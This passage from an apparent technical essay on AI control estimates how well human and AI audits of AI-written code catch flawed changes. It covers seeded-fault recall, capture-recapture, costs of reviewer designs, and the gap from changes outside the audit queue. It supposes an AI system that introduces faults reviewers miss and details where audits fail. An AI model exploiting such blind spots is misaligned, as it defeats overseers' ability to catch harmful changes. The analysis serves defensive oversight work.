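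A more plausible result is 36 found of 60. The measured recall *p̂* is then 0.6, and a standard formula, the Wilson score interval, gives the range of true recalls that fit the result reasonably well:

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is 47% to 71%, so the team may miss 29% to 53% of faults like the ones seeded. Seeding four times as many faults roughly halves the interval's width. If the team finds 144 of 240, for example, the interval is 54% to 66%. The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate precisely because ordinary work provides many sound changes. Ten queues with 192 false flags among 2,000 ordinary changes give an interval of about 8% to 11%.

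These calculations assume that each seeded fault provides separate evidence. If six auditors read the same ten seeded changes, the organisation has 60 verdicts but only ten faults, and one very hard fault can produce six misses. The formula gives too narrow an interval if it counts all 60 verdicts separately. For the same reason, 60 minor variations on one fault are much less informative than 60 different faults.

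### Estimating missed faults from the overlap between reviewers

If two auditors already read every change, the organisation can also estimate how many faults both missed, without planting any. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. Researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked. If most are, the population is probably small.

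Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's faults. If that reviewer finds half of all faults, the 10 finds imply a total of 20:

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of faults each reviewer found, and *m* is the number both found. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 faults, so an estimated 4 remain. The organisation should count real faults across the whole queue, because a single change rarely contains enough of them.

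The formula assumes that the auditors' misses are independent, so its result is too low if they tend to miss the same flaws. In ten of the invented queues, 80 flawed changes reach the auditors, half of them easy to detect and half hard. Two similar auditors find about 48 each. Their finds overlap on 36 changes, 32.4 easy and 3.6 hard. The formula gives an estimate of 48 × 48 / 36 = 64 flawed changes instead of 80.

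The two auditors have found 60 different faults, so the organisation would conclude that about 4 remain when 20 do. The estimated total is too low by a fifth, but the estimated number of missed faults is too low by a factor of five. It would also estimate each auditor's recall as 36/48, or 0.75, instead of 0.6. Easy faults produce most of the overlap, and a fault that nobody can recognise appears on neither list.

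Reviewers with different strengths can cause the opposite error. If one finds mostly easy faults and the other mostly hard ones, as in the earlier mixed pair, each finds 48 of the 80 faults, but only about 22 appear on both lists. The estimated total is then about 107, although this pair misses far fewer faults than two similar auditors.

Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on requirements documents that NASA professionals had inspected, comparing its estimates with the number of known defects the inspectors could have found. The estimates were usually too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the median error of the best version exceeded 27%. With four or five, versions that allowed some defects to be harder to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16%. Allowing for differences between inspectors improved accuracy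 little. The true errors may have been larger for the documents from real projects, because the known defects there were the ones people found later in development.

El Emam and Laitenberger are more positive about two inspectors, but they asked a different question. They simulated code inspections and used the estimate to decide whether a second inspection was worthwhile. The best method was a formula by Chapman, which corrects for small numbers:

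estimated total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

For two reviewers' lists of 12 and 10 defects with 6 in common, Chapman's estimator gives a total of 19.4 defects. Using such estimates to choose whether to reinspect code led to better decisions than never reinspecting it. A rough estimate can be good enough to prompt another inspection but too imprecise to support a safety claim.

The basic formula divides by zero when two reviewers' lists share no defects. This often happened at Lucent, so Porter and colleagues rejected the method. Chapman's formula still gives an estimate in that case, but it is very unstable when the lists are short. If two reviewers find two defects each, the estimate is 8 defects in total when they share none and 3.5 when they share one.

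They also considered following the code through testing and use, and counting the defects that turned up later. They regarded this as the most accurate method, but the results would arrive well after the project ended, and some defects might never be found. It can also be hard to tell whether a later defect was an original mistake or came from a new customer request.

### Where a good score can mislead

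A seeded-fault test measures recall on the faults somebody thought to include. Choosing faults from past projects helps, but people have already found all of those, so the hardest ones may be missing. According to Briand and colleagues, Musa and co-authors objected to Mills's method on similar grounds, arguing that seeded defects are much easier to find than natural ones.

If an audit finds 48 real faults and its measured recall is 0.6, the code probably contained about 80 real faults, so about 32 got through. If the seeded faults had been easier to find and the auditors had caught 80% of them, the organisation would estimate only 60 real faults and think that 12 had got through.

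Faults found after release provide a partial check. If several belong to types that the test never included, the organisation should add those types and stop applying the old result to them. An AI system may also start making new kinds of mistakes after an update, and a test built from the earlier version's mistakes would not include them.

Auditors may also behave differently when they expect a test. In *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories*, Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards (2020) note that most forensic laboratories rely on declared tests, in which examiners know they are being tested. Blind tests must resemble real casework, but they avoid this change in behaviour and can cover the whole laboratory process.

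Code auditors who know that faults have been seeded may read more carefully, even if they don't know where the faults are. That is good for safety as long as the seeding continues. If the organisation stops seeding after a three-month test, the measured recall may no longer apply, because the auditors have less reason to be alert and flawed changes are rarer.

Feedback can also make auditors less careful. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who see threats only in projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them no artificial item is present. A code auditor who learns that a fault was planted may likewise read the original change less carefully, so a different auditor should examine it. Delaying feedback until the end of the queue would also help.

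Tests can also become less informative over time. At the airport, the average score rose over the four years until it passed 90%. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. With most scores close to the maximum, it took 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7, compared with 93 at the start.

The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year. *Threat Image Projection*, from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, similarly requires 10% of an image library to be changed before the library can be approved again. That may be too little for code, because someone who has spent an hour reviewing a change is likely to remember it and may mention it to colleagues. It seems safer to use each seeded fault only once per team.

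### How to report recall in a safety claim

A safety claim should give recall as a range for each type of fault. Suppose the 60 seeded faults were 30 with a familiar pattern, such as SQL injection, and 30 without one, such as the negative number of vacation days. The invented result of 36 finds might then break down like this:

| Type of fault | Seeded | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
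| Familiar pattern | 30 | 27 | 90% | 74% to 97% |
| No familiar pattern | 30 | 9 | 30% | 17% to 48% |

The overall recall of 60% describes neither type of fault well, and it depends on the organisation having seeded equal numbers of each. If three quarters of the real faults had no familiar pattern, the same auditors would find 45% of them on average, which is below the overall interval of 47% to 71%. That interval allows for chance in which faults the auditors found, but not for a different mix of faults.

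The report should also give the false-alarm rate, the source of the seeded faults, the date of the test, and the time and tools auditors had for each change. If the organisation uses several reviewers or stages, it should score the final decision as well as each person's verdict, so that it can measure the combined recall directly instead of assuming that their errors are independent. The report should list as unmeasured any types of fault that the test did not include.

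If 80% of the flawed changes of each type reach the queue, the audit catches about 60% to 77% of all faults with a familiar pattern and 13% to 38% of those without one. These ranges would be wider if they included the uncertainty in the 80% figure. An organisation that does not know which type of fault its AI system will produce should base its safety claim on the lower range.

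## How much safety each design restores and what it costs

The table compares the designs on the invented queue of 200 changes, 8 of them seriously flawed. All the figures depend on assumed recall rates, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Design | Flawed changes caught (of 8) | Gap closed | Reviewer hours | Sound changes stopped (of 192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 4.8 | – | 200 | 19 |
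| Marking tool, marks shown first | 5.3 | 0.15 | about 200 | not estimated |
| General reviewer, then specialist | 5.8 | 0.30 | 292 | 6 |
| Two similar reviewers | 6.0 | 0.38 | 400 | 36 |
| Own search, then marking tool | 6.5 | 0.54 | 220 | 28 |
| Three similar reviewers | 6.6 | 0.57 | 600 | 52 |
| Specialist reads everything | 7.2 | 0.75 | 600 | 19 |
| Two complementary reviewers | 7.4 | 0.83 | 400 | 36 |

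The 220 hours for the auditor who searches first include 20 spent checking the tool's marks. Of every 10 flawed changes, 2 never reach the queue, and even the best design catches only 7.4.

The last row also rests on the most optimistic assumption, that the second reviewer finds 90% of the faults the usual auditor finds hard. In the railway signalling experiment, replacing one of two similar reviewers with someone who used a different method helped much less. If the hypothetical pair improved only in that proportion, it would catch about 6.4 flawed changes, which is still more than two similar reviewers catch in the same 400 hours.

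### The cost of each extra catch

The figures below show how many extra hours each design takes per extra catch, compared with one auditor. The first column of figures counts only reviewers' hours. The second adds four hours for every sound change that the audit stops, because somebody has to disprove the flag while the author waits. The third leaves out the hours for false alarms and counts specialists' hours double, treating the second complementary reviewer as a specialist.

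| Design | Reviewer hours only | With 4 hours per sound change stopped | With specialist hours doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own search, then marking tool | 12 | 32 | 12 |
| Two complementary reviewers | 76 | 102 | 152 |
| General reviewer, then specialist | 96 | 40 | 296 |
| Two similar reviewers | 167 | 224 | 167 |
| Specialist reads everything | 167 | 167 | 417 |
| Three similar reviewers | 219 | 291 | 219 |

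Searching first and then using the tool takes the fewest hours in every column, though the 12-hour figure depends on how quickly the auditor can check the tool's marks. The figure for three similar reviewers averages the second and third reviewers. The third takes 320 hours per extra catch.

Escalation is the design most sensitive to these assumptions. It stops 13 fewer sound changes than a single auditor does, so if each false stop takes up about seven hours, avoiding them saves enough to cover the whole chain. But if false stops take up no time and a specialist's hour costs more than about 1.35 times an ordinary reviewer's, adding a second reviewer similar to the first catches another fault more cheaply. If each false stop takes up four hours, that limit rises to about 1.9 times.

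Four hours per false stop may be too high. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) puts manual inspection at 10 to 20 minutes per alarm from static analysis tools, which check code without running it. At 20 minutes per false stop, the second column would almost match the first. However, an auditor's flag on a whole change probably takes longer to disprove than an alarm about one line.

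### If every fault is hard

Half of the flawed changes are easy to detect, which may make most of the designs look better than they are. A safety evaluation may have to allow for an AI system that tends to introduce faults reviewers miss, so the next table assumes that all 8 flawed changes are hard to detect. The general reviewer finds 60% of hard faults and the specialist finds 80%.

| Design | Recall | Flawed changes caught (of 8) | Gap closed | Hours per extra catch |
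|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 0.30 | 2.4 | – | – |
| General reviewer, then specialist | 0.48 | 3.8 | 0.26 | 61 |
| Own search, then a tool that marks 30% of hard faults | 0.49 | 3.9 | 0.27 | 13 |
| Two similar reviewers | 0.51 | 4.1 | 0.30 | 119 |
| Three similar reviewers | 0.66 | 5.3 | 0.51 | 140 |
| Own search, then a tool that marks 60% of hard faults | 0.68 | 5.4 | 0.54 | 7 |
| Specialist reads everything | 0.80 | 6.4 | 0.71 | 100 |
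| Two complementary reviewers | 0.93 | 7.4 | 0.90 | 40 |

Three similar reviewers now catch only slightly more than one auditor caught in the mixed queue. Yet an extra catch costs less than before in almost every design, because a single auditor now misses so many faults. An organisation that looked only at cost per catch could think its audit had improved when its protection had become much worse.

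The difference is even larger if missing one serious fault is enough to do damage. If success on one change doesn't affect the chance of success on the next, three similar reviewers have about a 3% chance of catching all eight hard faults. A specialist who reads everything has a 17% chance, and the complementary pair has a 56% chance.

The complementary pair does so well only because "hard" here means hard for the first reviewer. If the AI system's faults are hard for both reviewers, the pair catches 4.1 of them, the same as any two similar reviewers. The result for the tool also rests on an assumption, that the auditor accepts 90% of correct marks. An auditor who lacks the knowledge to recognise a fault may also dismiss a mark on it. If the auditor accepted only half the correct marks, a tool that marked 60% of the hard faults would raise recall to 0.51 instead of 0.68.

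Faults that are hard for auditors to find may also be hard for the trusted model that fills the queue. Fewer than 8 of the 10 flawed changes would then reach an auditor, and every design would catch fewer of them.

### How good current marking tools are

The invented tool marks 60% of faults. Two tests from 2026 give very different figures for real tools. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gave AI reviewers 174 changes to open-source Python programs, each with one known defect. The best systems found about a third of the defects, and Google's commercial tool, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%. AI judges still rated 78% of Gemini's comments useful, so a team can't tell how many defects a tool finds from how sensible its comments sound.

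Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes from 98 public repositories. Each change contained a bug that developers had confirmed and fixed, with half of the bugs fixed before the change was merged and half afterwards. The best reviewer identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier.

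The newer models explain part of the difference between the two tests. Also, all the defects that Pereira and colleagues used had reached the finished program, whereas human reviewers had caught half of the bugs in the other test, and AI reviewers found that half more easily.

| Share of faults marked | Source of the figure | Caught, marks shown first | Caught, own search first |
|---|---|---|---|
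| 8% | Commercial tool tested by Pereira and colleagues | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 33% | Best systems in the same test | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 60% | Invented case | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| 72% | Best AI reviewer tested by Yang and colleagues | 5.9 | 6.9 |

An auditor who sees the marks first catches fewer faults with either of the two weaker tools than the 4.8 an unaided auditor catches. This assumes that recall on unmarked faults drops to 0.3 however poor the tool is, but people might learn to ignore a tool that finds little. Still, searching before seeing the marks is safer when nobody knows how good the tool is.

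Tools may perform worse on an organisation's own code than on public code. Yang and colleagues found that performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large private code bases. With a drop that large, their best AI reviewer would find about half of the bugs. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the public ones. But tools may do better on the serious faults that an audit is meant to catch. In the test by Pereira and colleagues, a system using GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of high-severity defects and 27.0% of medium-severity ones.

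### The time it takes to check comments

The best AI reviewer in the study by Yang and colleagues made about six comments per change, ranked by severity. Checking all of them would take much longer than the 20 hours in the invented case. The next table uses that reviewer's results on the bugs that human reviewers had missed. It assumes that each comment takes ten minutes to check, which is the lower figure for static-analysis alarms, and that the auditor accepts 90% of correct marks.

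| Comments checked per change | Share of missed faults they mark | Extra catches | Checking time | Hours per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 1.0 | 33 hours | 32 |
| 3 | 55% | 1.6 | 100 hours | 63 |
| 5 | 64% | 1.8 | 167 hours | 90 |

With five comments per change, the tool no longer has a clear advantage over escalation or a complementary reviewer. The fourth and fifth comments add a quarter of a catch for 67 hours' work. That is about 260 hours per catch, more than a second similar reviewer takes. If each comment took three minutes to check, they would take about 80 hours per catch. An organisation should measure how long its auditors take to check a comment before deciding how many to show them.

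A second AI tool can filter out some of the false alarms. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, the best methods removed 94% to 98% of false alarms, and the methods tested cost between about 0.1 and 12 cents per alarm. Such a filter can also remove correct marks, so the organisation should include the filter when it tests the audit with seeded faults.

### A combined design

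The three approaches can also be combined. Suppose an auditor reads every change and records a verdict, and a marking tool then checks the same change and flags it only if it finds something serious. The organisation stops a change that both flag and merges one that neither flags. If only one flags it, a specialist spends three hours reviewing the change and decides whether to merge it.

Suppose the tool flags 60% of the flawed changes, whether easy or hard, and 15% of the sound ones. On average, the tool and the reviewer both flag 2.9 of the 8 flawed changes. Only one of them flags another 3.8, and the specialist catches 3.5 of those. The total caught is 6.3, which closes 0.48 of the gap. The specialist also receives 42 sound changes, which brings the total work to about 338 hours, with 90 added hours for each extra catch.

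The combination catches slightly fewer flawed changes than the auditor and tool do without a specialist (6.5), because the specialist wrongly releases some of those they flagged, but it stops only 7 sound changes instead of 28. Adding the specialist takes 118 hours, so it is worthwhile only if each false stop wastes about six hours or more.

Alternatively, the organisation could stop everything the auditor flags and send the specialist only the changes that the tool alone flags. This catches 6.5 flawed changes in about 284 hours and stops 22 sound ones. The specialist then judges the tool's marks, which makes sense if ordinary auditors often dismiss correct marks.

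The most damaging overlap is between the auditor's misses and the tool's, because the specialist never sees a change that neither flags. The first version of the design catches 5.8 faults if the tool instead flags 90% of the easy faults and 30% of the hard ones, as the auditor does, and 6.9 if the tool flags 30% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones.

Yang and colleagues' study gives a rough measure of this overlap. Their best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers caught, but only 64.2% of the bugs that humans missed. At these rates, the combined design catches about 6.6 flawed changes. It would catch 6.8 if the tool found the same number of bugs independently of the auditor. The real loss could be larger, because the test contains no bugs that everybody missed.

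The specialist may also miss some of the same flaws as the auditor, and the marking tool may miss some of the same flaws as the trusted model that chose the queue. Adding a second AI tool may help little for the same reason. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which studied reviews of scientific papers, found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI reviewer. If the same pattern holds for code review, a person and a tool make a better pair than two tools.

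### What AI review and human review cost

AI review is cheap compared with an auditor's time. The table shows published prices and what they would come to for the whole queue.

| AI reviewer | Price per review | Price for 200 changes |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, "Lite" setting | $0.05–1 | $10–200 |
| GitHub Copilot, "Balanced" setting | $0.25–5 | $50–1,000 |
| Best AI reviewer tested by Yang and colleagues | $2.97 | $594 |
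| Anthropic's Code Review | $15–25 | $3,000–5,000 |

The Copilot prices are GitHub's own estimates. They leave out the computing time that reviews use, which GitHub (2026) began counting against customers' allowances in June 2026. The price of Anthropic's *Code Review* is an average, and customers can have it run every time a developer updates a change. Reviewing a change four times would cost $60 to $100.

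If an auditor costs $100 an hour (an assumption, not a survey figure), a second similar reviewer costs $20,000 per queue, or about $16,700 per extra catch. If Anthropic's tool performed like the invented one, it would cost $7,000 per queue, with $5,000 for the reviews and $2,000 for checking its marks, or about $4,100 per extra catch. With the $2.97 reviewer, checking three comments per change for ten minutes each would cost $10,000, about 17 times as much as the reviews themselves.

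Paying for more computing does not always improve reviews much. Yang and colleagues found that using several AI agents per review improved performance by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost. Instructions that encouraged a single agent to explore more improved it by 5.8% at 1.10 times the cost. Before paying for a larger system, an organisation should try better instructions, which also made a large difference to human reviewers.

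### Scarce reviewers and longer delays

Many organisations may not find the extra reviewer hours at any reasonable price. In the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, the typical developer spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing code. Reading the invented queue a second time would take all the weekly reviewing time of 20 to 33 such developers.

Since AI began writing code, keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% of those developers and easier for 22%. About a third said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. While 78% said AI review had improved the quality of their reviews, people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because a heavy load had led them to try it.

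Other reports support this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a survey in which about a quarter of respondents called low-effort AI-generated changes from newcomers a major problem. TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content* reports Anthropic's claims that its code output per engineer grew by 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic sells a tool for this problem, so its claims are weaker evidence than an outside study.

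*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* shows that the share of changes a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% at the company where each reviewer's load doubled. The share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half of all changes were still approved without comment. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, but a company could count such a change as reviewed even if the reviewer had barely looked at it.

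Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and follow-up fixes did not increase. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but neither measure would detect a serious fault that nobody has noticed yet.

Reviews also took longer. AI-written changes spent about 20% more time between the first human review and merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. At the peak, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written comment took at least 114 hours from start to finish. In 2026 this threshold was still about 73 hours, compared with 63 before the increase. Escalation would add the wait for a specialist to these delays.

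By April 2026, the company was spending $856 per developer each month on one AI coding tool, up from $42 the previous July. At $100 an hour, $856 would pay for eight or nine hours of review per developer each month. Money alone may not solve the problem if too few people know the code well enough to review it.

### Better audits or more audits

Auditing more changes is the only option here that can catch the 2 flawed changes outside the queue. Suppose one auditor spends 200 extra hours reading the next 200 changes in the trusted model's ranking. In the best case, these include both flawed changes, and the auditor catches 1.2 of them on average. That brings the average total caught to 6.0, the same as adding a second similar reviewer, which also takes 200 hours.

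The best case is unlikely. If only one of the two is among the next 200 changes, the extra catch takes 333 hours. If the ranking outside the queue is no better than chance, reviewers may have to read up to 9,800 changes to find both, which takes more than 8,000 hours per catch.

In general, an hour spent on a new change is worth more than an hour spent on a second reading if

*d* × *r* > *D* × Δ*r*

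Here *d* is the share of added changes that are flawed, *D* is the share of the existing queue that is flawed, *r* is the auditor's recall, and Δ*r* is the recall that the second reading adds. Both readings take an hour. If *D* is 0.04 and *r* is 0.6, auditing more changes is better than adding a second similar reviewer when more than about 1 in 100 of the added changes are flawed. The threshold is about 1 in 190 for a third similar reviewer and about 1 in 45 for a complementary reviewer.

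An organisation therefore shouldn't keep adding similar reviewers to the same queue. If one of the next 200 changes is flawed, reading them takes about as many hours per flaw caught as adding a third reviewer. An auditor who searches the code before looking at the marking tool's output finds 82% of the flaws instead of 60%, so each flawed change added to the queue is also more likely to be caught. If reading a change and checking its marks takes 1.1 hours, the time per flaw caught falls from 333 to about 270 hours.

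As the audit improves, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from changes that never reach it. With one auditor, 3.2 flawed changes get through the audit and 2 never reach it. With the complementary pair, only about 0.6 get through, so nearly four in five of the flawed changes that escape were never audited. Improving the audit further can then achieve very little.

The organisation can estimate *d* by seeding faults before the trusted model selects changes. If many of these faults rank just below the cut-off, a longer queue would catch more of them. If they are scattered throughout the ranking, the organisation needs a better way to select changes.

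The organisation could run a different AI reviewer on every change outside the queue. At $2.97 each, reviewing 9,800 changes costs about $29,000, as much as 291 hours of an auditor's time. If the reviewer marks 60% of the flawed changes and an auditor confirms 90% of those, the organisation catches about 1.1 more flawed changes. Each extra catch costs about as much as 270 hours of an auditor's pay, not counting time spent on false alarms. A reviewer that cost a tenth as much would be more attractive, but only if it rarely flagged sound changes. If it flagged 15% of them, auditors would have almost 1,500 more changes to read.

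Growth in AI-written code makes the choice harder. At the company, changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier level and reviewers to 1.5 times. If the invented organisation's output and its auditors' time grew by the same factors, it would audit about 1% of its changes instead of 2%. A larger share of the flawed changes would probably never reach an auditor unless the trusted model became better at ranking changes.
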